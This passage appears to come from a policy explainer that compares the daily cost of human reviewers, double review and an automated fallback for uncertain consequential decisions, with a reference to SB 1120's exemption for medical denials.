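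A company can exempt some classes from the calculation. It might require a person to approve every account closure, or set a separate error limit for each language, and then use the calculation to allocate the remaining reviews. SB 1120 exempts medical denials in this way, since an insurer can't avoid the review requirement by showing that review costs more than it saves.

If the company exempted all 100 uncertain consequential cases from the fallback and required a person to decide them, its total daily cost would rise from $18,420 to $27,820. Reviewers would also miss about six errors a day that the fallback would have prevented. To match the $30 fallback, they would have to catch 93.5% of errors.

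If two reviewers checked each case and each independently caught 70% of errors, together they would catch 91%. The two reviews and the remaining errors would cost $44 per case, bringing the total to $19,820 a day. To have people decide these cases, the company would pay $1,400 a day more than under the combined policy. The cost would be higher if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors.
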